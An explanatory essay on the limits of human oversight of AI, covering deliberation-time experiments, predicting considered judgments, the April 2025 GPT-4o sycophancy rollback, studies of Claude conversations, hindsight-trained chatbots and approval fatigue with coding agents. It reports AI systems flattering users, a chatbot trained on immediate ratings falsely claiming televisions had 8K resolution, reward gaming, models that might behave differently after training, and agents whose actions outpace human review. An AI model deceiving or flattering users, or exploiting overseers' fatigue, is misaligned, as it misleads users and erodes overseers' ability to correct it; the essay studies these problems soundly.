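An overseer may be given an argument along with a question, perhaps by the AI system requesting permission, and she needs enough time to judge whether the argument is good. In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene tested whether more time helps people do this. Participants read about consensual incest between adult siblings, along with either a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. Some judged it immediately and others after two minutes. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had two minutes.

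That result would be a good reason to slow overseers down if it were reliable, but *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) failed to replicate it in two preregistered studies of Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the time to think nor the strength of the argument made a difference. Among 717, a strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for those with time to think. The researchers concluded that the original effect either does not exist or depends on the setting or the sample.

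Considering opposing arguments seems to change moral judgments more than extra time alone. Corral and Rutchick (2023), in *The effects of explicit reasoning on moral judgements*, ran four experiments with the switch and footbridge dilemmas. Some participants answered right away, and others waited two minutes first. Others considered arguments against the answer most people give, with or without a two-minute delay before or after. The delay alone did not change judgments, and neither did arguments for the usual answer. Arguments against the usual answer moved people away from it, but mostly in the switch dilemma, where intuitions are weaker. The effect was strongest when participants considered the arguments first and then had two minutes before answering, so time may help once people have arguments to think about.

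That suggests the developers could easily add the strongest argument against approval to the sub-agent request, instead of holding the form open for two more minutes. Judging by the footbridge results, this would probably help less when the overseer already has a strong reaction.

Haste may impair overseers' ability to explain their judgments more than it affects the judgments themselves. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a preregistered study of 1,686 people, some of whom did an extra mental task while answering. Those with the extra task gave fewer reasons and were more often unable to justify their judgment, but they did not change it. Developers who collect written explanations along with ratings can therefore expect the explanations to get worse before the ratings do.

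### Reflective people and longer periods

In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) note that researchers have struggled to replicate the effects of both time pressure and prompts to reflect. They add that these methods may not change how much people reflect. If so, the null results give less reason to think that reflection has no effect on judgments.

Evidence from comparing different people has held up better. People who do well on tests of reflective thinking, such as puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) found this link across eight studies. But reflective people may differ from impulsive people in many ways besides how much time they take.

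Gouiran and Cova also show that the link depends on the question asked. In earlier research they discuss, scores on a reflection test correlated with calling the sacrifice permissible but optional (*r* = 0.17 and 0.29 in two studies) but did not predict calling it required (*r* = −0.03 and −0.13). Gouiran and Cova argue that this is partly because reflective people are more lenient, and their own experiments with 455 and 428 participants support this. Asking overseers "May the system do this?" could therefore divide careful and hasty people differently than asking "Should the system do this?"

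Reflection also doesn't always lead people to favour the greater good. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which thinking about the reasons for a choice made people more sensitive to moral norms but did not change their sensitivity to consequences. Developers therefore can't correct hurried labels by shifting them all in a utilitarian direction.

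Judgments change over days or months, though not always because of reflection. In a Duke University thesis, Rehren (2020) compared the stability of several kinds of moral judgment and found that it was hard to explain why people changed their minds by pointing to new reasons. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, found that teaching can change moral views. But a philosophy course gives students much more than time, because a teacher chooses the arguments and their order.

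Together, the experiments give little reason to think that a few more minutes would change the average verdict on a moral question that people already understand. That is reassuring for some overseers, but it doesn't settle the sub-agent case. The dilemmas state every relevant fact, so participants could use extra time only to think, whereas someone deciding whether negative feedback harms software would use it to learn more facts.

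The dilemmas also have no answer key. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that deliberate answers are correct by definition. If a person says "no" after three seconds and "yes" after three minutes, the experiment alone can't show which answer is better. Factual questions are easier in both respects, because people can make progress on them and researchers can check their answers.

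### One person, three deadlines

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) used factual questions to study how people's answers change when they have more time. They wanted to know whether an algorithm could use mostly quick answers to predict what a person would conclude after careful thought.

The researchers devised two tasks. In the first, people made rough estimates to compare quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. In the second, they judged whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true, and could search the web. The correct answers came from PolitiFact, whose professional fact-checkers had assessed the statements. Participants answered with a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

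Each person answered the same question up to three times. For estimation questions, people had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to give a final answer. For political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. People could stop early, so some "slow" answers took half a minute or less.

The estimation data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions, and the political data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. The median participant answered five questions in each task. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. In an earlier pilot with paid online workers, it was hard to find a payment scheme that rewarded effort without encouraging people to look up the answers or enter 50 per cent every time.

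Many people started near 50 per cent and became more confident, in one direction or the other, as they got more time. Those who were confident at first were less likely to change. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but the gap was smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped. Extra time seems to have helped mainly people who already knew they were unsure, so it may help an overseer who admits doubt more than one who confidently approves a request after reading half of it.

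### Predicting the slow answer

Let *h*(*q*, *u*, 2) be the slow answer of person *u* to question *q*, and let *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2) be the algorithm's prediction of it. The researchers scored each algorithm by its mean squared error over the set *T* of held-out cases:

error = (1/|*T*|) Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²

If a person's final judgment is 0.9 and the algorithm predicts 0.6, that case contributes a squared error of 0.09. The algorithm is scored against the person's own conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is true.

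The researchers had slow answers for every question that people had finished, but they wanted to imitate a project that could collect only a few, so they hid most of the slow answers from the algorithms during training. Under "light" masking, they removed the medium and slow answers for 60 per cent of person-question pairs and only the slow answer for another 30 per cent, which left 10 per cent of the slow answers. Under "heavy" masking, the figures were 90 and 7 per cent, which left 3 per cent.

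| Prediction method | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 10% left | Estimation, 3% left | Politics, all slow answers | Politics, 10% left | Politics, 3% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Always 50 per cent | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

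The regression pooled all the answers to a question and ignored who had given them. Collaborative filtering is a method used to recommend films to people based on ratings by others with similar tastes. On estimation questions, the regression had 29 per cent less error than always guessing 50 per cent when it was given all the slow answers. Collaborative filtering had 19 per cent less error even with only 3 per cent of the slow answers. On political statements, the corresponding reductions were only 10 per cent for the regression and 7 per cent for collaborative filtering.

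The algorithms kept most of their advantage with only a small fraction of the slow labels, but that advantage was already small. An error of 0.098 corresponds to a typical miss of 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50 per cent. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, since collaborative filtering did slightly better on estimation questions with 3 per cent of the slow labels than with 10 per cent.

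The test was also harder than the idea behind it required, because the algorithms usually had to predict a person's slow answer without seeing that person's fast answer to the same question, which should be the most useful clue. Evans and colleagues removed the fast answer 80 per cent of the time, and the medium answer every time, to keep the test cases separate from the training data.

The researchers called the dataset a poor test. Fast and slow answers were too similar for an algorithm to learn much about how thought changes a judgment. The researchers also could not separate differences between people from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to make much use of a question's wording. The last problem is serious for AI oversight because a method that relies on other people's answers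 can't help with a request that nobody has judged yet.

Evans and colleagues recommended tasks that take more research to answer, and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little. They also suggested questions without objective answers. They had begun one such task, asking researchers how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. The study therefore never tested how well considered value judgments can be predicted.

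### Many fast labels and a few slow ones

The main reason to mix labels from fast and slow judgments is that slow ones take too long to collect in large numbers. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* gives the example of a judgment that takes five hours of research and thought. Nobody can collect a million of those, whereas people make fast judgments all the time. Evans and colleagues imagine a student looking for a video lecture. Clicks and likes show viewers' quick reactions, but the student would rather know what someone concluded after checking the lecture's sources. A developer could pay for a few such checks, learn how they relate to the quick reactions, and predict what checks of other lectures would find.

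Some invented numbers show when this is worth doing. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of labour and wants the average considered rating for one class of requests. A slow rating takes 5 hours and a fast one 30 seconds. She can buy 200 slow ratings, or she can buy 100 slow ratings and 60,000 fast ones. In the mixed plan, she picks the 100 requests at random, makes sure they have fast ratings too, and calculates

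estimate = *S* + *k*(*F* − *f*)

where *S* is the average slow rating of the 100 requests, *f* is their average fast rating, and *F* is the average fast rating of the whole class. The factor *k* is the slope that best predicts slow ratings from fast ones.

If fast and slow ratings have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mixed plan's estimate is about (1 − ρ²)/100 times the variance of a single slow rating. With only slow ratings, it would be 1/200 times that variance. The mixed plan is therefore more precise when ρ is above about 0.71. At ρ = 0.9, it is as precise as roughly 520 slow ratings. At ρ = 0.5, it is only as precise as about 133, and the developer would have done better to skip the fast ratings.

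The method also corrects for systematic error, which collecting more fast labels alone cannot do. If haste adds 2 points to every fast rating, *F* and *f* both rise by 2, so their difference stays the same. The proposal is therefore more promising than the modest 2018 results suggest.

But the correction works only for the kind of request the developer sampled. Suppose all her slow ratings are of questions about medicines, where haste adds 2 points, and she then subtracts 2 points from fast ratings of requests to create sub-agents. If haste had lowered those ratings by 1 point, they are now 3 points too low. Ought wanted systems that recognise unfamiliar cases and act cautiously, for example by asking a person for guidance. In this example, that would mean collecting slow ratings of sub-agent requests before correcting anything.

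Better language models would remove one of the obstacles that Evans and colleagues faced. They found it difficult to train the models of the time on so little data without overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training examples. A current model can already estimate roughly what a blue whale weighs and interpret questions that were not in its training data.

Knowing the facts is different from knowing what a person will conclude about them. Evans and colleagues tested an imaginary predictor that knew every correct answer and assumed that people would give it with full confidence. Its error on estimation questions was 0.216, far worse than always guessing 50 per cent. A second version predicted the average probability that people gave to true or to false statements, which reduced the error to 0.111, still worse than the 0.098 from pooling other people's answers. A capable model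 trained to predict an overseer would have to learn her doubts and mistakes as well as the facts.

### Predicting a committee

If an AI system could predict slow judgments well enough, people might not need to make them. In an online exchange about human oversight, one participant argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, and that a sufficiently good AI could predict its behaviour. Before an important decision, the AI would predict what the committee would say about the proposal after a given amount of time, such as six months, and treat the prediction as feedback, without anyone having to wait. The participant added that real committees are easier to manipulate than predicted ones. This resembles proposals for agents that act on predicted approval, but here the AI predicts the judgment of a group that has had time to deliberate.

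The other researchers in the exchange asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. In their view, people would still have to evaluate what the system had learned, and keep doing so as values change. They also warned that a system might behave well during training and differently afterwards. Evans and colleagues could compare each prediction with a real answer because the answer took a few minutes, whereas a committee that deliberates for six months provides two comparisons a year.

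Even if the predictions are perfect, the question "What would the committee conclude after six months?" may have no single answer. The same participant had pointed out that people's conclusions can change with fairly arbitrary differences in what they read or in how someone frames the arguments. Corral and Rutchick's participants shifted their views when they considered opposing reasons, and Oktar and colleagues' findings suggest that a syllabus can have a lasting influence. A committee on sub-agents might forbid negative feedback if it began with Tomasik's case for the moral importance of artificial learners, but allow it if it began with an estimate of what the ban would cost.

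The participant proposed looking for an account of human values that is robust to inconsistency and disagreement. One way to attempt this would be to predict the verdicts of 100 committees, each given a different reading list and wording of the question. If 95 would forbid negative feedback, the system has a fairly firm answer. If 55 would forbid it and 45 would allow it, the verdict depends on what a committee reads, and the system should leave the sub-agents alone or ask. Somebody still has to choose the lists, and if one company compiles them all, the committees may agree for that reason alone.

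## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and ratings given in the moment

Chatbot users also supply training labels when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. Their advantage over paid annotators is that they know what they wanted when they asked. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on these clicks to ChatGPT's training, and it withdrew the resulting model within days.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, is the fuller of OpenAI's two public accounts. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff knew that something was wrong. The model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday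 it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This behaviour is called sycophancy. A sycophantic system tells users what pleases them, even when something else would be more accurate or more useful.

### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the finished model. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including fresher data, better use of memory from earlier conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

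Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while 60 per cent of users would approve of the candid reply and 90 per cent of the flattering one. If user approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the candid reply's advantage is

0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.3*w* = 0.2 − 0.5*w*.

Training favours candour when *w* is below 0.4 and flattery when it is above, so the model's behaviour can reverse even if the primary signal stays the same.

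### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated evaluations, which generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they rely largely on the same kind of judgment as the new training signal. If users approve of flattery when they read it, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the test.

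OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. Its expert testers did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed those impressions against the good results and released the model because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI can document the dates, the new reward signal, the test results and the missing evaluation, but it is much less sure about the cause. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that this had led to overly supportive, disingenuous replies. Three days later, its more cautious "early assessment" was that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory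 made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Neither account compares the model with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would isolate the signal's effect. The episode is therefore good evidence that tests based on users' approval can miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence that training on that approval caused the fault.

### The rating comes before the consequences

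Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to send his manager an angry letter of resignation. The chatbot praises his courage. He feels understood and clicks thumbs-up, and training makes similar replies more likely. He sends the letter and regrets it two weeks later. By then he has no reason to return to the conversation and nobody asks him about it, so the thumbs-up remains his only feedback in the training data.

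More time to think before clicking might not have helped, because he needed to know how his manager would react, and that had not happened yet.

Sycophantic responses can harm people who don't get to rate them, such as someone the user is in conflict with. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and others in which talking to sycophantic models made people less willing to repair such conflicts.

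### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for such effects in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for these distortions.

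A small AI model first discarded conversations to which the question barely applied, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgments, "moderate" meant that the user regularly treated the AI as the arbiter of right and wrong, and "severe" meant that the user systematically handed moral judgment to it. If the rating was moderate or severe, the larger model also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as an expression of regret.

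According to a summary by Anthropic, about 1 in 70 conversations had mild potential for distorted value judgments, 1 in 210 had moderate potential and 1 in 2,100 had severe potential. The moderate and severe cases came to 7,883 conversations. Most often the AI judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users nearly always asked for these judgments, with questions like "am I wrong", and rarely disputed them.

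These figures count how often people delegated a judgment, whether or not the AI's judgment was good. The check on the classifier was also lenient. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so a classifier that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The patterns were consistent across subjects, which suggests that the difference did not arise just because people discussing their relationships rate more generously than people whose code has failed.

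Conversations with signs that harm had already occurred, in the form of a distorted action or value judgment, however, had substantially fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. In one group of about 50 cases from the December sample, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached. Many said they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

The study compared different conversations rather than following people over time, so it does not show that people approved at first and changed their minds later. The classifier also looked for expressions of regret, among other signs, so a low rating was partly built into the category, as the researchers acknowledge. The evidence on value judgments is especially thin. The researchers found no actual distortions in the December sample, although they report ratings for such cases in the feedback data.

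Someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never tell it, or may do so in another conversation, which the researchers could not connect to the first. They therefore think their counts of actual harm are probably too low. People who click the rating buttons may also differ from those who don't, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more candid reply.

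A further experiment suggests that user approval does not always carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that take over the user's judgment, and had a Claude model generate 32 replies to each. They then picked the best replies using a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of problematic replies. This fits OpenAI's belief that other signals can hold sycophancy in check, though here they did not reduce it. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

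### Asking again after a month

The obvious remedy is to ask people again once they know more. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, proposed this for recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, video sites and online shops. These systems often learn from clicks and viewing time, but many people report watching more television than they endorse afterwards.

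Stray and colleagues suggested showing users a summary of what the system had recommended over the past month and how they had used it. Users would spend some time reflecting on the summary, then rate how happy they were with it or how well it matched their goals. Some technology companies have used versions of this idea under the name "the regret test". Stray and colleagues drew on arguments from AI alignment, political philosophy and bioethics that informed, deliberative "and perhaps retrospective" evaluations are better than immediate ones. A monthly review could be all three, but a pop-up asking "Still happy with this?" a month later would only be retrospective.

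In the invented example above, suppose that after a month 70 per cent of users would approve of the candid reply and 40 per cent would approve of the flattering one. Training on those later ratings would favour the candid reply, however much weight they were given.

But if someone has seen 600 videos and rates the month 3 out of 7, the developer can't tell which recommendations to change. Shorter intervals help. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a seven-day study of social media use, participants filled in a two-to-three-minute survey each evening. They rated how much they regretted the day's phone use, and separately whether they had spent more time on it than intended and whether the time had been meaningful. A chatbot developer could ask about one particular reply a week later, for a small random sample of conversations. The method of correcting many fast ratings with a few slow ones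 would then apply.

### Trials of delayed feedback

The most direct test of training on hindsight comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They argued that a user who rates a chatbot immediately is predicting how well things will turn out, based partly on what the chatbot has just said. The chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. Their method shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The simulation does not depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggeration no longer earns a better rating, even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate.

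Researchers tested this with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping task, a customer who needed 8K resolution might ask the chatbot which of three televisions had it. Another language model played the customer and supplied the training ratings. As the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but the real value of their choices fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

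The researchers then had 200 people use the finished shopping chatbots. Participants decided whether to buy a product and then rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
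| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings barely differ, so a company that compared them in an A/B test based on thumbs-up clicks could easily have released the worse one.

But the "hindsight" in this trial came within the same session and concerned a fact anyone could check. A simulation can show that a television lacks 8K resolution, but it is much harder to simulate whether a person will be glad in two years that they left a marriage.

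Most trials with real delays have evaluated systems without training them. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who had set goals with a chatbot were initially 0.86 standard deviations more willing to recommend the experience than a control group. Two weeks later the gap was 0.32, which suggests that the early enthusiasm was exaggerated but had some basis.

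Other developers measure what users do later, which is easier than asking them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot, whose developers tested updates by measuring a week of use. For version 12, the reward model, which predicts ratings, scored the new replies to users' prompts higher 70.7 per cent of the time, but the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 per cent in the week-long live test. The developers concluded that they had overfitted to the reward model.

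People may keep returning to a chatbot without approving of it, though. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude compulsively and became distressed when they could not reach it. These people would look like successes by any measure of engagement. The developers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, try to guard against this in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). They train on the predicted probability that a user will return, but combine it with signals related to the user's welfare that limit how the system may raise that probability.

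### When the later judgment is worse

The best warning before the April release came from testers whose quick impression, formed before they saw any consequences, was that something was off. They were right, but they were also experienced, they were judging the model's behaviour in general, and the model was not flattering them about a decision they cared about. A developer may therefore gain as much from changing who rates the model as from changing when they rate it.

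People do not always recognize their mistakes later, either. Sharma and colleagues found people who had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI endorsed, and who then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most of them still expressed belief rather than regret, and conversations of this kind had more thumbs-up ratings than average. If these people were asked to rate the conversations again a month later, they might still approve of them.

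People who rate an experience later can also blame the wrong thing. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer asked some people 123 questions and others 46. In both groups, those who finished gave similar ratings at the end of the call. In a follow-up survey, far more of the people with the short version reported a good experience, and they also thought the interviewer had understood them better and sounded more natural. Both groups had the same interviewer, and a manual check of the recordings found no substantial difference in its behaviour. The follow-up showed that the long survey had been tiresome, but a developer who trained on those answers might have tried to fix the interviewer's voice.

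A survey of users can miss the people who had the worst experience, because they may have stopped using the product. Suppose 100 people follow a chatbot's advice, 30 come to regret it, and 20 of those 30 leave. A survey of the remaining 80 would find 10 with regrets, or 12.5 per cent instead of 30. Training a system on such surveys would do little to discourage advice that drives people away.

The hardest case is when the system has changed what the person values. Liang and colleagues' theory assumes that the user's preferences stay the same, which is reasonable when the user is buying a television. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot that tells someone in a troubled relationship to put self-protection before communication. If she adopts that priority and lives by it for a year, she may sincerely rate the advice as excellent, but by a standard she learned from the chatbot. Training on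 her later rating would reward the system for changing her values.

One safeguard is to record what people want before the conversation and compare the outcome with it, as the evening survey did when it asked participants how long they had intended to spend on their phones. But people also change their priorities for good reasons, and this comparison would count it as a bad outcome when someone learned to leave a harmful relationship.

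## Approving the actions of AI agents that work faster than people read

Chatbot users rate a reply after reading it. An AI agent can run programs, edit files and send messages, and its overseer often has to approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. The agent waits for her decision, so the work stops while she thinks.

Programmers have the most experience of approving agents' actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs the user's approval to edit a file, run a command or read anything outside the folder it started in. The user can allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four of them relied on approval prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's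 ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to grant it in advance.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users accept nearly all of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share at 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97 per cent. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were harmless.

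In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated reviewer that replaces the prompts. Tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. The study didn't vary how long people had to answer. The command was plainly dangerous, so more time would probably have helped, but only if the testers had used it to read the command.

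Many users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupt rises from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way.

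Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can also interrupt only what they notice, as Wiener argued about the off switch.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Code usually passes a further check before it goes into use. A developer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer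 was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

Because there were also more developers, total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
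| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from about 56 to about 69 per cent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its pull requests through careful human review, rather than simply by reviewing faster. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging and drew about 9 per cent more comments. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in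 2026.

This was one company with unlimited AI budgets, but there are similar signs elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 open-source repositories. People reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary pull requests there, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. So when people do review AI-written code, they often put effort into it.

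### Why few reversals prove little

The share of pull requests that only undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly at He and colleagues' company, so one might conclude that lighter review did no harm.

But a revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it and decide to undo the change. Suppose that at each of two companies, 50 of every 1,000 pull requests contain a serious fault. At the first, careful reviewers catch 30, and colleagues who know the code well spot and revert half of the remaining 20 within weeks. At the second, hurried reviewers catch only 10, and colleagues who have read less of the code spot and revert a quarter of the remaining 40. Both companies revert 10 pull requests, or 1 per cent, but the second is left with 30 undiscovered faults, compared with 10 at the first.

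He and colleagues treat the flat rates only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers merge more.

Reverts are also weak evidence about values. Suppose an agent adds a feature that stores customers' locations indefinitely. The feature works, so nobody reverts it, but the reviewer might have objected if she had thought about what the customers would want.

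### The time it would take to read everything

Agents that work together can produce far more text than a software company's review queue contains. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on noze's company blog.

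Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each takes about 194 hours. That is nearly five working weeks for one person, or a day's work for about 25 people. The pharmacist had ten seconds for a pair of short answers. If understanding a message in context takes two minutes, the total is about 2,330 hours, more than a year of full-time work. A filter that picked out one message in a hundred would reduce this to 23 hours, but the overseers would then depend on the filter.

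### What a habitual "yes" means

A programmer may click "approve" because she wants the action, trusts the agent in general, expects to be able to undo any damage, or just wants the prompt to go away, and the click is the same in every case.

How much it reveals depends on how often she would also have approved something bad. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and she approves 98 per cent of harmless commands and, like the testers, 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones. After she says yes, the probability that the command is dangerous is

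(0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.0088.

Her approval lowers the risk that a command is dangerous from 1 per cent to 0.88 per cent. Late in a long session, when she approves 95 per cent of dangerous commands, her approval lowers the risk only to 0.97 per cent. If she refuses dangerous commands at the testers' overall rate of 13.6 per cent, a refusal raises the risk to about 6.4 per cent, so her rare refusals are much more informative than her approvals.

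A system that treats each yes as endorsement therefore misspecifies her values. It should conclude only that she permitted one action, perhaps without reading it. If it concludes that she wants actions of this kind, more hurried approvals won't correct the mistake.

*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its independence to its user. In one test, the system inferred from an invented user's 95 per cent approval rate that the user preferred fewer check-ins, so it could skip the approval step for low-risk plans. It still had to ask when there were signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files. The inference may be right if the user reads every request and likes what she sees, but if she has stopped reading, skipping approvals removes some of her remaining chances to object.

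Users can make the same mistake about themselves. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 43 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule such as one letting the agent run any Python program. In practice, such a rule permits almost anything, and it extends an approval that made sense for one script to every later one.

### Automation bias and Article 14

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Like fatigue, it can lead people to approve actions they haven't properly checked, but showing fewer prompts should help only those who are tired of them, not those who assume the agent knows best. He and colleagues cite warnings from older automation research that people come to rely too much on a system when they can't keep up with supervising it, so a heavy workload may cause both fatigue and automation bias.

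Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible, according to the law firm DLA Piper. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and interrupt it. They must also remain aware of automation bias.

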